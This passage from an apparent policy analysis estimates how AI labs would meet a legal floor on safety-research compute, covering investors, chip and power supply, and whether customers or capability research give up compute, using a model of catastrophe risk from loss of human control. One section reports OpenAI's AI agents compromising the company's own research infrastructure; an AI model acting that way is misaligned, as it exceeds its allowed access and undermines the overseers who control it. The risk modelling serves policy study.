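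Small developers are the most likely to run out of money. A start-up with no revenue and $300 million in the bank might spend $200 million a year, including $120 million on research compute, with the usual 6 percent of that for safety. Under a 25 percent floor, maintaining the same amount of capability research would cost another $30 million a year, and its money would last 15.6 months instead of 18. If investors won't provide more until it finishes a model that takes 18 months to develop, it can't afford the extra compute. It will have to cut capability research or salaries, or find investors willing to pay earlier.

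A rule could exempt such developers by applying only above some amount of compute or spending. It would then mainly cover labs that could pay for a larger total compute budget, and exclude those for which the fixed-budget assumption is most clearly right. The exemption would probably be sensible, since small developers do little of the most advanced research. But if small labs in a trial cut capability research by a fifth, researchers would learn little from that about how Anthropic or Google would respond.

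### Whether investors would see a cost or a lower risk

So far, this section has assumed that the floor doesn't affect how much investors provide. In practice, they may provide less if they think a floor will hurt returns, or more if they think it makes the company a safer investment. If a lab spends all it can raise, either change alters its total compute budget. If investors cut the example lab's budget by 5 percent, the lab has 95 units and can use 71.3 for capability research. If they raise it by 5 percent, the lab has 105 units and can use 78.8.

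Investors would probably see a safety floor as a cost. During the autumn, they were already worried that spending on AI might not pay off, and a floor would add spending that brings in no customers. A possible regulatory crackdown by Congress was one of the things that made some investors nervous before Anthropic's listing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. After reading the prospectus closely, thezvi concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Shareholders who believe in that plan won't like a rule that slows it down.

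Investors could still favour a floor if it prevented a disaster that would ruin the company. Suppose the floor costs Anthropic $75 billion by the end of 2030, as in the rough estimate above, and the company is worth $1.5 trillion. Ignoring interest, shareholders would break even if the floor lowered the chance of the company becoming worthless by about 5 percentage points. Investors are unlikely to expect that large a reduction from one rule unless they already think the danger is considerable. A floor on every lab might achieve more than a voluntary effort of the same size, because an accident at one lab could lower the share prices of all of them, and no lab can buy safety research for its rivals.

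The closest thing to a test came on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. At a market value of around $1.3 trillion, that rise was worth about $90 billion, nearly eight times the estimated yearly cost of a safety floor.

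We can't attribute the whole rise to the delay. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, though the company hadn't confirmed this and some experts doubted it. Investors may have bought shares because the rumours made them think Anthropic's technology was more advanced than they had realised. The price was also volatile. If the shares kept their 7 percent gain until the close that day, they must have risen by about a third between their low on the previous Wednesday and the weekend, before Amodei announced anything.

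The delay also differed from a legal floor because Anthropic chose it and could end it. It may have reassured investors by showing that Anthropic's managers had the danger under control, which a floor imposed by law wouldn't show about any particular company. Amodei himself described the delays in launching models as "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. At most, the episode suggests that investors don't automatically punish a lab for putting safety ahead of speed.

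Even if Anthropic's shareholders objected to buying extra compute, they would have little power to stop it. The company's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote, so other investors can object mainly by selling their shares. Selling matters less to a company with $237 billion than to one that needs to raise money every few months. A fall in share prices after a safety floor took effect would therefore reduce compute most at labs like OpenAI, which were already closest to their spending limits.

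## Whether the extra chips and power can be bought

Even a rich lab can raise its total compute only if someone has chips to sell. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had more cash than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, but its customers wanted more compute than it had. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links the rise to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Demand surged while the company's compute, in the filing's words, "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", so Anthropic earned more from each chip.

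A safety floor that took effect without warning would run into the same delay. Anthropic would have to meet most of it with chips it had ordered more than a year earlier, plus whatever it could rent at short notice.

### From a contract to working chips

Labs rent most of their chips, so an order goes through several companies. A chip designer such as Nvidia reserves production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers, memory companies supply high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins the processors and memory into one component. The lab can use the chips only after they have been tested and a cloud company has installed them in a data centre with enough power.

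Chip fabrication was already short of capacity in early 2026, when nearly every major family of AI chips was moving to TSMC's N3 process. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to be unable to fully meet demand for at least two years because it must first build and equip new cleanrooms, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Customers can't easily switch manufacturers because Samsung and Intel lag behind TSMC at this level and designers commit to a manufacturer one to three years ahead, as the research firm TrendForce explained in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺*.

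Later reports don't suggest this shortage has eased. By July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Investment analysts quoted in 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* thought TSMC's shortfall would widen to 15–20 percent in 2027.

Packaging is also tight, but capacity is growing. Tools for CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging technology for AI chips, used to arrive three to six months after an order and now take up to eight. Industry estimates put TSMC's capacity at about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports a slower forecast from the Taiwanese press, with capacity growing from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 260,000 two years later.

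The research firm DIGITIMES expects customers to need advanced packaging for about 180,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If TSMC's packaging capacity rose steadily from 106,000 to 227,000 over that year, it would average about 167,000, or 7 percent too little. But AMD and Nvidia are sending some of their server processors to other packaging companies, and analysts quoted in 世界新聞網's *台積電號召夥伴 加入衝刺先進封裝* expected the packaging gap to shrink from 20 to 10 percent during 2026. Testing may also delay supply, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and its Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long.

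High-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, so supplying AI leaves memory makers with less capacity for everything else. TrendForce expected contract prices for server memory to rise by 13 to 18 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and to keep rising through the second half of 2027, according to Akash Network, which itself sells compute. If that forecast is right, the memory shortage will last at least another year.

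Finished chips still need a building and electricity, and labs' contracts allow for delays in both. Either side can cancel $34.9 billion of Anthropic's $41.3 billion deal with the cloud company Lambda if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility in time. Anthropic pays Nscale only as capacity arrives and passes acceptance.

A floor could require a lot of power. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If the lab in the running example used one gigawatt for its 100 units of research compute, the 25.3 extra units would need 253 megawatts and about 121,000 of these chips.

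In June 2026, the US energy regulator FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and plans to set up data centres of its own. Even when Anthropic pays for an upgrade, the grid operator still has to approve the connection and someone has to build the upgrade.

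Fabrication is probably the tightest step across the industry, because other packagers can take some of TSMC's overflow but no other company can yet replace its N3 production. At a particular site, power could be the limit even if chips were plentiful. Buyers care about the total wait. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026) reports that the head of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, said in June 2026 that it took 12 to 15 months to get 1,000 chips. This is one buyer's experience, but it is close to Anthropic's 12 to 18 months.

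### Contracts that keep the total from shrinking

The long wait encourages labs to sign contracts years ahead, and these contracts also make it hard to cut compute. Reuters reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade, and that it either couldn't cancel about 80 percent of this or would owe the money even if it didn't use the chips. Those figures came from an early draft of its prospectus, and its commitments have grown since. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

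Such contracts matter most for a lab with a demand elasticity above 1. If e is 1.5 and chips are available at the going price, the lab in the example responds to a 25 percent floor by cutting its total from 100 units to 89.3. But if it has to pay for all 100 units anyway, it saves nothing by leaving 10.7 idle, so it will use 75 for capability research and 25 for safety research, as the fixed-budget assumption predicts. A lab with an elasticity of 0.5 would like to grow to 112 units but can't get the chips, so it also ends up with 75 and 25. For the first year or so, labs with very different preferences could therefore respond to a floor in the same way.

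A lab might avoid this by renting its unwanted chips to someone else. SemiAnalysis has heard of customers dividing up their clusters and subletting them. If a lab's contract allows this and rents are high, the lab can earn money from every chip it doesn't use, so it has a reason to use fewer after all.

Some of Anthropic's contracts are flexible, too. Its deal with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are available, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as the $10 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore shed a large amount of compute during 2027, or SpaceXAI could cancel when Anthropic most wanted to keep it.

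A growing lab can also end up with less compute than it planned by ordering less. If it cancels nothing but signs no new contracts, its compute keeps growing until its existing orders are filled, so a floor's effect on total compute would appear only in later deliveries. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, but some of the chips it has ordered since will not arrive until between 2028 and 2031. An investor who saw new orders rise after a floor took effect would learn little about how much safety research the lab could do that year.

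### One lab against the whole industry

Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments in one quarter of 2026, despite the shortage. It could do this because one lab can outbid others for chips that already exist. A safety floor on all labs would make them bid for the same chips at the same time, so one lab's purchase might only take compute from another.

The compute available to a group of buyers is what suppliers deliver minus what everyone else takes. Suppose the group has a share k of the market, suppliers have an elasticity of h, and other buyers have a demand elasticity of g. The supply elasticity that the group faces is then

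(h + (1 − k) × g) / k

If a lab buys a tenth of all compute, suppliers can't deliver any more and g is 0.5, the lab still faces an elasticity of 4.5, because a small price rise leads other buyers to give up a little of their compute, which is a lot for one lab. If the floor covers labs that buy 60 percent of compute, they face an elasticity of only 0.33. The next table applies a 25 percent floor in a market with no additional chips, assuming e is 0.5 for every covered lab.

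| Share of the market under the floor | Supply elasticity faced | Capability units | Total units | Price of compute | Compute used by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 83.0 | 110.7 | +2% | −1% |
| 30% | 1.17 | 81.2 | 108.2 | +7% | −3% |
| 60% | 0.33 | 78.5 | 104.6 | +15% | −7% |
| 100% | 0 | 75 | 100 | +25% | |

Capability units are per lab, from a starting level of 100. If only one lab is covered by the rule, it can keep close to the 84.0 units it would keep with unlimited chips, even though the world's chip supply has not grown. This isolates the effect of supply. In practice, that lab might cut more than the table shows, because in the contest models its demand elasticity is higher than it would be if its rivals faced the same rule.

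Buyers with less money or shorter contracts are the most likely to lose out. SemiAnalysis describes labs renewing contracts for their old clusters instead of giving them up, which keeps the chips from smaller customers who rent for one to three years. Reserving supply early also helps. TrendForce reports that Nvidia noticed the shortage early and reserved large amounts of wafer production, packaging and memory, while Google and others could not get enough of some key components. If a safety floor took effect for every lab on the same day, a lab that had anticipated it might have a real advantage.

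TSMC could also make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips by moving a quarter of its N3 phone production to AI, according to SemiAnalysis. That is small compared with the 26 million high-end AI chips that DIGITIMES expects companies to ship in 2027, though a Rubin chip is more powerful than most of them. AI's share of N3 production was already on course to rise from just under 60 percent in 2026 to 86 percent in 2027. If the remaining 14 percent also went to AI, N3 production for AI would increase by only about 16 percent. As AI's share grows, less production is left to move from other products to meet a floor.

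### What rental prices say about supply

Rents for AI chips usually fall as the chips age, but in 2026 they rose. The price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. By then, customers had booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites Silicon Data figures in which H100 rents rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August.

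Estimates of the increase vary. Silicon Data reports that the hourly rent for the newer B200 chip rose from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. Figures from Ornn Data, which the venture capital firm a16z published in October, show rents since January up 120 percent for the B200, 160 percent for the H200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Different dates and contract types may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. List prices also rose. In October, the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 and for a B200 from $7.15 to $8.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

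The supply elasticity calculated from such figures depends on which ones are used. In September 2026, a customer in China offered 18 percent more than the top of the usual price range for a three-month rental of H100 servers and found none available, according to SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*. That suggests an elasticity of zero. But TSMC may raise its packaging prices by 20 percent while its capacity more than doubles, which suggests an elasticity of about 4.2.

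Neither number is a proper estimate of supply elasticity. The customer wanted a few servers in a small market at one moment, and another customer that accepted a different chip had more success. TSMC began expanding long before the reported price rise because it expected more orders at any given price. Measuring elasticity would require seeing how suppliers responded to a rise in demand that they hadn't already planned for. Gan notes that a model of how installed compute responds to regulation would have to include investment and building times.

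High prices can even reduce supply for a while. In early 2026, the rising cost of memory led manufacturers to charge much more for AI servers. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters because they expected lower profits, according to SemiAnalysis. A floor that pushed up the price of memory could have a similar effect.

The price of additional chips may also differ from the average. TSMC is reportedly considering raising its prices for advanced wafers by 5 to 10 percent in 2027. Customers who want more than their original allocation might also pay premiums, which could raise some costs by as much as 25 percent. Extra chips for a safety floor would be this kind of order. However, wafers are only part of the cost of compute, and TSMC hasn't confirmed any of these increases, including the one for packaging.

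### Three horizons

The share of a floor that labs can meet by adding compute depends on how long they have to respond. The next table uses a different supply elasticity for each period and applies a 25 percent floor to all frontier labs. The elasticities are guesses based on the lead times above. They describe the supply available to the labs as a group, including compute the labs can take from other buyers.

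| Time since labs learned of the floor | Supply elasticity assumed | Capability / total units if e = 0.5 | Change in price if e = 0.5 | Capability / total units if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a year | 0.1 | 76.4 / 101.9 | +21% | 74.5 / 99.3 |
| One to three years | 1 | 80.9 / 107.8 | +8% | 71.7 / 95.6 |
| More than three years | 5 | 83.1 / 110.8 | +2% | 68.8 / 91.7 |

Most new orders arrive too late to add compute in the first year. The supply elasticity is still slightly above zero because labs can keep old chips running longer, rent a few on short contracts and use the ones they have more fully. It is below the 0.33 in the earlier table because labs can't take over other buyers' chips until those buyers' contracts end. The fixed-budget assumption is therefore nearly right for this period, whatever the labs' demand elasticity.

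Between one and three years, new chips arrive, but an elasticity of 1 may be too optimistic if TSMC remains short of capacity for most of that time. At an elasticity of 0.3, a lab with e = 0.5 would keep 78.2 units of capability research and grow to a total of 104.3. After three years, TSMC can have new factories running, and chip designers can have moved some work to its competitors. Power might then limit growth instead, in which case the middle row could apply for much longer.

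For a lab with e = 0.5, better supply can raise capability research only from 75 units to 84, because beyond that point the lab doesn't think more is worth the money. Demand may also change over time. If labs learn to do more with fewer chips, e could rise along with the supply elasticity, and a lab could move from the e = 0.5 column to the other one.

The periods in the table start when labs learn of the floor, which could be well before it takes effect. If Congress passed a floor with 18 months' notice, labs could order chips and meet more of the floor by adding compute. With a month's notice, they would have to take nearly all the safety compute from other work. A government that wants slower progress therefore has a reason to give little warning, while one that mainly wants more safety research should announce the rule early.

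### Floors in months of growth

Because labs' compute grows so quickly, it can help to express a floor as the number of months of growth needed to offset it. If compute doubles every d months and the total has to grow by a factor of m, the answer is

months = d × log₂(m)

For a 25 percent floor on the example lab's research compute, m is 1.253. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, it grows by that factor in about two months.

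| Change | Factor | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety floor of 10% of research compute | 1.04 | 0.4 months | 0.8 months |
| Safety floor of 25% | 1.25 | 2.0 months | 3.9 months |
| Safety floor of 50% | 1.88 | 5.5 months | 10.9 months |
| Capability research cut from 64% to 5% of all compute | 12.8 | 22 months | 44 months |

Anthropic's quarterly compute bill quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion, which fits Gan's doubling time. But spending can grow faster than the number of chips if prices rise. If the average price Anthropic paid had risen by 20 percent, its compute would have grown 3.3-fold and doubled about every seven months, so a 25 percent floor would equal 2.3 months of growth.

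If the lab's growth continues on the original schedule, its capability research stays two months behind where it would have been without the floor. After two months, that research is back to 94 units, but without the floor it would have had almost 118. To avoid falling behind at all, the lab would have to receive every later delivery two months earlier than planned.

That requires a large increase in orders. Suppose the floor will take effect in a year and the lab had planned to grow from 100 units to 400 by then. To keep its planned capability research, it now needs 501 units, so it has to buy 401 instead of 300, a third more. The proportional increase would be larger for a lab that had planned to grow more slowly: one that had planned to grow from 100 to 200 units would have to buy 151 instead of 100.

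The last row of the table shows the effect of the AI Futures Project's two minimums on a lab that gave 64 percent of its compute to capability research, like the one in Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure. The lab would have only 5 percent left for capability research, so it would need 12.8 times as much total compute to do as much of it as before. It would have to bring its deliveries forward by 22 months, which is longer than the 12 to 18 months between Anthropic's purchases and their use. Paying more would not bring forward the delivery of chips that TSMC hasn't made yet.

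If the published safety work is worth another 5 percent to capability research, as the group assumes, the factor is 6.4, or about 16 months of growth. Even under this strict rule, a lab that kept to its planned purchases would be back to its original rate of capability work, measured in compute, by then.

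## Whether customers or capability research give up the compute

For about a year after a lab learns of a floor, it can't add much compute, so most of the extra safety research has to run on chips the lab already uses for something else. The lab with Gan's split has 50 units in capability research, 5 in safety research and 45 serving customers. A floor of 25 percent of all compute requires another 20 units for safety. If those units come from serving customers, customers lose 44 percent of their compute and capability research carries on as before. If they come from capability research, it shrinks by 40 percent.

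A safety floor alone lets the lab choose whether to take the compute from customers or from capability research. Two labs with the same chips and the same safety share could therefore develop stronger models at quite different speeds.

### Lost revenue against slower progress

A lab loses least by taking compute from wherever the last unit is worth least. Suppose the last unit is worth $12 million a year in both capability research and serving customers. Each unit the lab removes raises the value of the next one by $100,000 in research and $200,000 in serving customers. To free 20 units, the lab loses least by taking 13.3 from research and 6.7 from customers, because the next unit is then worth $13.3 million in either use.

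Much of the value of the compute that serves customers is revenue. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers, at most 27 percent of its compute bill, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about $6.80 of revenue per dollar of compute. If safety research took about 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute, as its July figure implies, a 25 percent floor would require another $1.9 billion of safety compute per half-year. If all of that came from paying customers, they would keep about a fifth of their compute. If revenue fell in proportion, Anthropic would lose $12.9 billion in six months, five times the $2.5 billion it would cost to meet the floor by buying extra compute instead, if any supplier could deliver it.

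The actual loss would probably be smaller. Anthropic could start by cutting free access to Claude, which cost up to $640 million and could supply about a third of the compute. It could also raise prices. Gan cites estimates that when AI companies charge 1 percent more for their models' output, customers buy only slightly more than 1 percent less in the short run. If the figure were 1.1 percent, Anthropic could charge four times as much for the remaining fifth of its output and lose only 13 percent of its revenue, or $2.2 billion. The estimates probably don't hold for a price increase that large, and customers would leave if a rival had spare capacity. A floor on every lab would make leaving harder, since the rivals would be short of compute too.

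If Anthropic took the $1.9 billion from capability research instead, that research would shrink by about a third, and its models would come out later. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has said the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. A lab acting alone could lose its lead through a delay of that length, but an equal delay at every lab would not change their order.

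Anthropic's recent spending suggests that it would protect research from cuts. Its compute bill grew by $6.6 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. About 71 percent of the increase went to training, research and internal use and 21 percent to paying customers, although customers wanted more than Anthropic could sell them. Gan infers that the company values a unit of research compute more than the revenue it would earn from customers. This seems plausible, though Anthropic might also turn customers away because it doesn't want to raise prices. If Gan is right, a lab like Anthropic would tend to meet a safety floor by giving customers less compute, while a regulator worried about catastrophe would rather it cut capability research.

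If a lab gives up revenue now, it has less money to spend on compute later. OpenAI's *the full stack behind abundant intelligence* describes a cycle in which growth pays for further research, infrastructure and safety work. Taking compute from customers could therefore still slow capability research, but mostly a year or more later, when the lab lacks the chips that the lost revenue would have bought.

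In practice, labs would probably cut their weakest products and projects first. OpenAI closed its video generation business in 2026 to free compute for its main models. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it didn't have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Researchers there must apply to senior executives for computing credits. People close to the company said in *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) that those who didn't work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disputed this account and said that long-term research still used most of the company's compute. A safety floor would add another claim on compute that managers already ration.

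### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

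OpenAI later reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips running reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra, its newest model, were testing safety and security improvements. Those chips would normally have been making Astra more capable, so in this case the compute came from capability research.

The next restriction had a different effect. On 7 August OpenAI moved Astra to more secure systems because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, Astra's chip allocation fell by another 59.2 percent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. The other models must have been using about three times as many chips as Astra, so the total fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers apparently moved most of the chips to other experiments.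 The data cover only reinforcement learning, but they suggest that limiting one kind of capability research doesn't by itself give safety research more compute.

Anthropic's six-week delay also mainly affected model development, moving the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Mathur reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mostly from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, and then assigned more than 100 additional people. Some of the inference staff may have worked on serving customers. Customers will also wait longer for new models because Anthropic paused the general release of its most advanced ones, according to Scripps News. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models.

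A lack of money can't explain Anthropic's delay so soon after its stock market listing, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it, according to Mathur. But a late start for one model doesn't show how much compute went to safety, because the chips could run other capability experiments in the meantime, as OpenAI's did.

Both companies acted voluntarily and chose what to give up. They slowed the development of the models that worried them, which makes sense as a temporary response to a particular danger. A lab required to spend 25 percent on safety every year, whether or not it saw a danger, might prefer to take the compute from customers.

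### How Gan compares the two sources

Gan asks whether a regulator should take compute from customers or from capability research. The model covers a lab's progress from the point where AI can do all of its coding to the point where AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator wants to minimize that chance. In the main case, it may take away at most 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received over the 18 months and delay any level of capability by at most 12 months.

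Because Gan treats total compute as fixed, any extra compute for safety must come from customers or capability research. The gain in safety research is the same either way. In Gan's model, half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share from 5 to 25 percent therefore speeds up learning by only 62 percent.

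Taking compute from customers reduces the services they get but doesn't delay capability research. Taking it from capability research slows that work, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also prolongs exposure to danger. Customers lose here too, because they get better models later.

Customers may also have to wait longer for compute. Capability research no longer needs its half of the chips once the 18 months are over. If customers can use those chips at once, their share rises to 95 percent, and any delay postpones that increase. A delay hurts them much less if they can't use any of those chips, because their share then returns to 45 percent.

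Gan makes the comparison at a point where customers have already paid to raise safety's share to 14.8 percent, which leaves them 35.2 percent. The value of their services grows with the square root of their compute, so finishing would raise it by

- √(95 / 35.2) − 1 = 64 percent if they can use all the freed chips
- √(45 / 35.2) − 1 = 13 percent if they can use none

Slowing research reduces risk with less sacrifice when this rise is below 34 percent, so the break-even share for customers afterwards is 35.2 × 1.34², or 63.5 percent. Customers should give up the compute when their share is above that threshold, and capability research should give up some as well when it is below.

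The threshold moves a long way when Gan changes the inputs.

| Change to the model | Threshold | Who should give up the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on how much customers can use |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Research |
| Research starts with 35% | 46.6% | Customers |
| Research pace responds weakly to compute (exponent 0.3) | 98.2% | Research |
| Research pace is proportional to compute (exponent 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
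| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% | Research |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116.0% | Research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Value of services grows with the fourth root of compute | 239.9% | Research |
| Value of services grows with the 0.75 power | 42.9% | Customers |
| The period lasts 9 or 36 months | About 61% | Depends on how much customers can use |

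A threshold above 100 percent means that taking compute from research loses less value than taking it from customers, however much compute customers can use. A large research share has this effect because losing one unit slows a large programme less than a small one. As customers lose compute, each further unit is worth more to them, so taking it from them becomes the greater loss.

Anthropic is close to the dividing line, which Gan puts at a research share of 64 percent. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers. On those figures, the compute should come from research. But the 73 percent includes free users and safety research. Without them, the share could be as low as 62 percent, using Tom's Hardware's upper estimate for free access, which would leave the source of the compute uncertain.

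In the main case, compute taken from customers can supply a constant safety share of up to 14.8 percent, which lowers the modelled risk from 75 to 57.7 percent. Using more of the safety compute early lowers the risk further, to 51.0 percent, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk from everything that follows. In that plan, safety's share starts at more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Taking compute from capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

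The AI Futures Project's floor would instead start low and rise later. The two approaches would be compatible if the floor finished rising before AI could do all of a lab's coding. If it rose afterwards, safety research would get the extra compute when, in Gan's model, it helps least.

These results rest on assumptions rather than measurements. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain about both how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to control. The group also supposed that good regulation could reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates from it how productive safety research must be. Gan also assumes the 50/5/45 split and a tenfold rise in research speed as the AI improves. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the early-spending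 plan lowers it to about 14 percent, and the 63.5 percent threshold doesn't change. So the model may be more useful for comparing the two sources of compute than for predicting how dangerous AI is.

### How long a 25 percent floor would delay progress

Gan's "research clock" turns a cut in capability research into a delay. With compute doubling every 6 months, the square-root rule makes research speed double every 12 months even before the AI gets any better at research. If a cut multiplies the speed by m throughout, the lab finishes after T months, where

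2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) / m

With no cut, m is 1 and T is 18 months. If all 20 units for a floor of 25 percent of all compute come from research, its share falls from 50 to 30 percent and m is √(30/50), or 0.775. The right-hand side is then 3.36, so T is 21.0 months. The next table also includes an equal split and the chance of catastrophe in each case, calculated from Gan's equations.

| Who gives up the 20 units | Capability research | Customers | Delay | Modelled risk |
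|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50 | 25 | 0 | 46% |
| Half each | 40 | 35 | 1.3 months | 42% |
| Capability research | 30 | 45 | 3.0 months | 36% |

Risk is lowest when the compute for safety comes from capability research, because safety knowledge then has longer to accumulate. But if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, the longer exposure to risk would outweigh the extra learning, and taking the compute from customers would reduce risk more.

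The lab that cuts research to 30 percent builds up 2.7 months of its 3.0-month delay by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. It loses little time after that because it reaches the later levels with more compute than it would have had on the original schedule, which makes up for much of the cut. The AI Futures Project sees the early delay as a weakness of constant shares, because it would rather have the extra time late, when the AI is more dangerous but can also do more useful safety research.

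The estimate of no delay when customers give up the compute may be slightly optimistic because Gan's model leaves out the compute that lost revenue would have bought. If the lost revenue left the lab with 10 percent less compute from month 12 onwards, the lab would finish about a week late. With 30 percent less, it would finish a month late. The effect is small because most of the missing chips would have arrived near the end of the period or after it.

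Anthropic postponed its training run by six weeks. A lab would have to cut capability research by 21 percent, from 50 units to about 39, throughout the 18-month period to end it six weeks behind. Anthropic's progress may slip by less than that, since its researchers can keep testing ideas before the training run starts.

A legal minimum on customers' share of compute prevents the lab from choosing the zero-delay option. If the law required customers to get at least 45 percent of compute, all 20 units would have to come from capability research, and the delay would be 3.0 months. With a minimum of 35 percent, customers could give up at most 10 units, and the delay would be at least 1.3 months.

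The AI Futures Project's 70 percent minimum goes further, giving customers 25 more units and safety 20 more. Capability research falls from 50 units to 5, a delay of 15 months by Gan's clock. If the safety work advances capability as much as another 5 units of research would, as the group assumes, the delay is 10 months. To stop labs from evading the minimum, the group would forbid them to train on customers' data or buy data generated by other companies' AI. Otherwise a lab could count compute as serving customers and still use the results to build its next model.

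### Whether research speed follows the square root of compute

Gan's square root is an assumption, so it needs testing against evidence from real labs. The best recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one.

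The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI that helps with the research, but considers that number very uncertain.

Growth in compute may have sustained the old rate of progress while AI assistance raised it. Gan's equation appears to conflict with this. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use was about five times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. If that bought five times as much research compute, the equation's square-root rule would make research 2.2 times as fast, so compute alone could explain the whole acceleration. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab needs steadily more compute just to keep its old pace. Compute was already growing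 fast before October 2025, yet progress hadn't doubled then.

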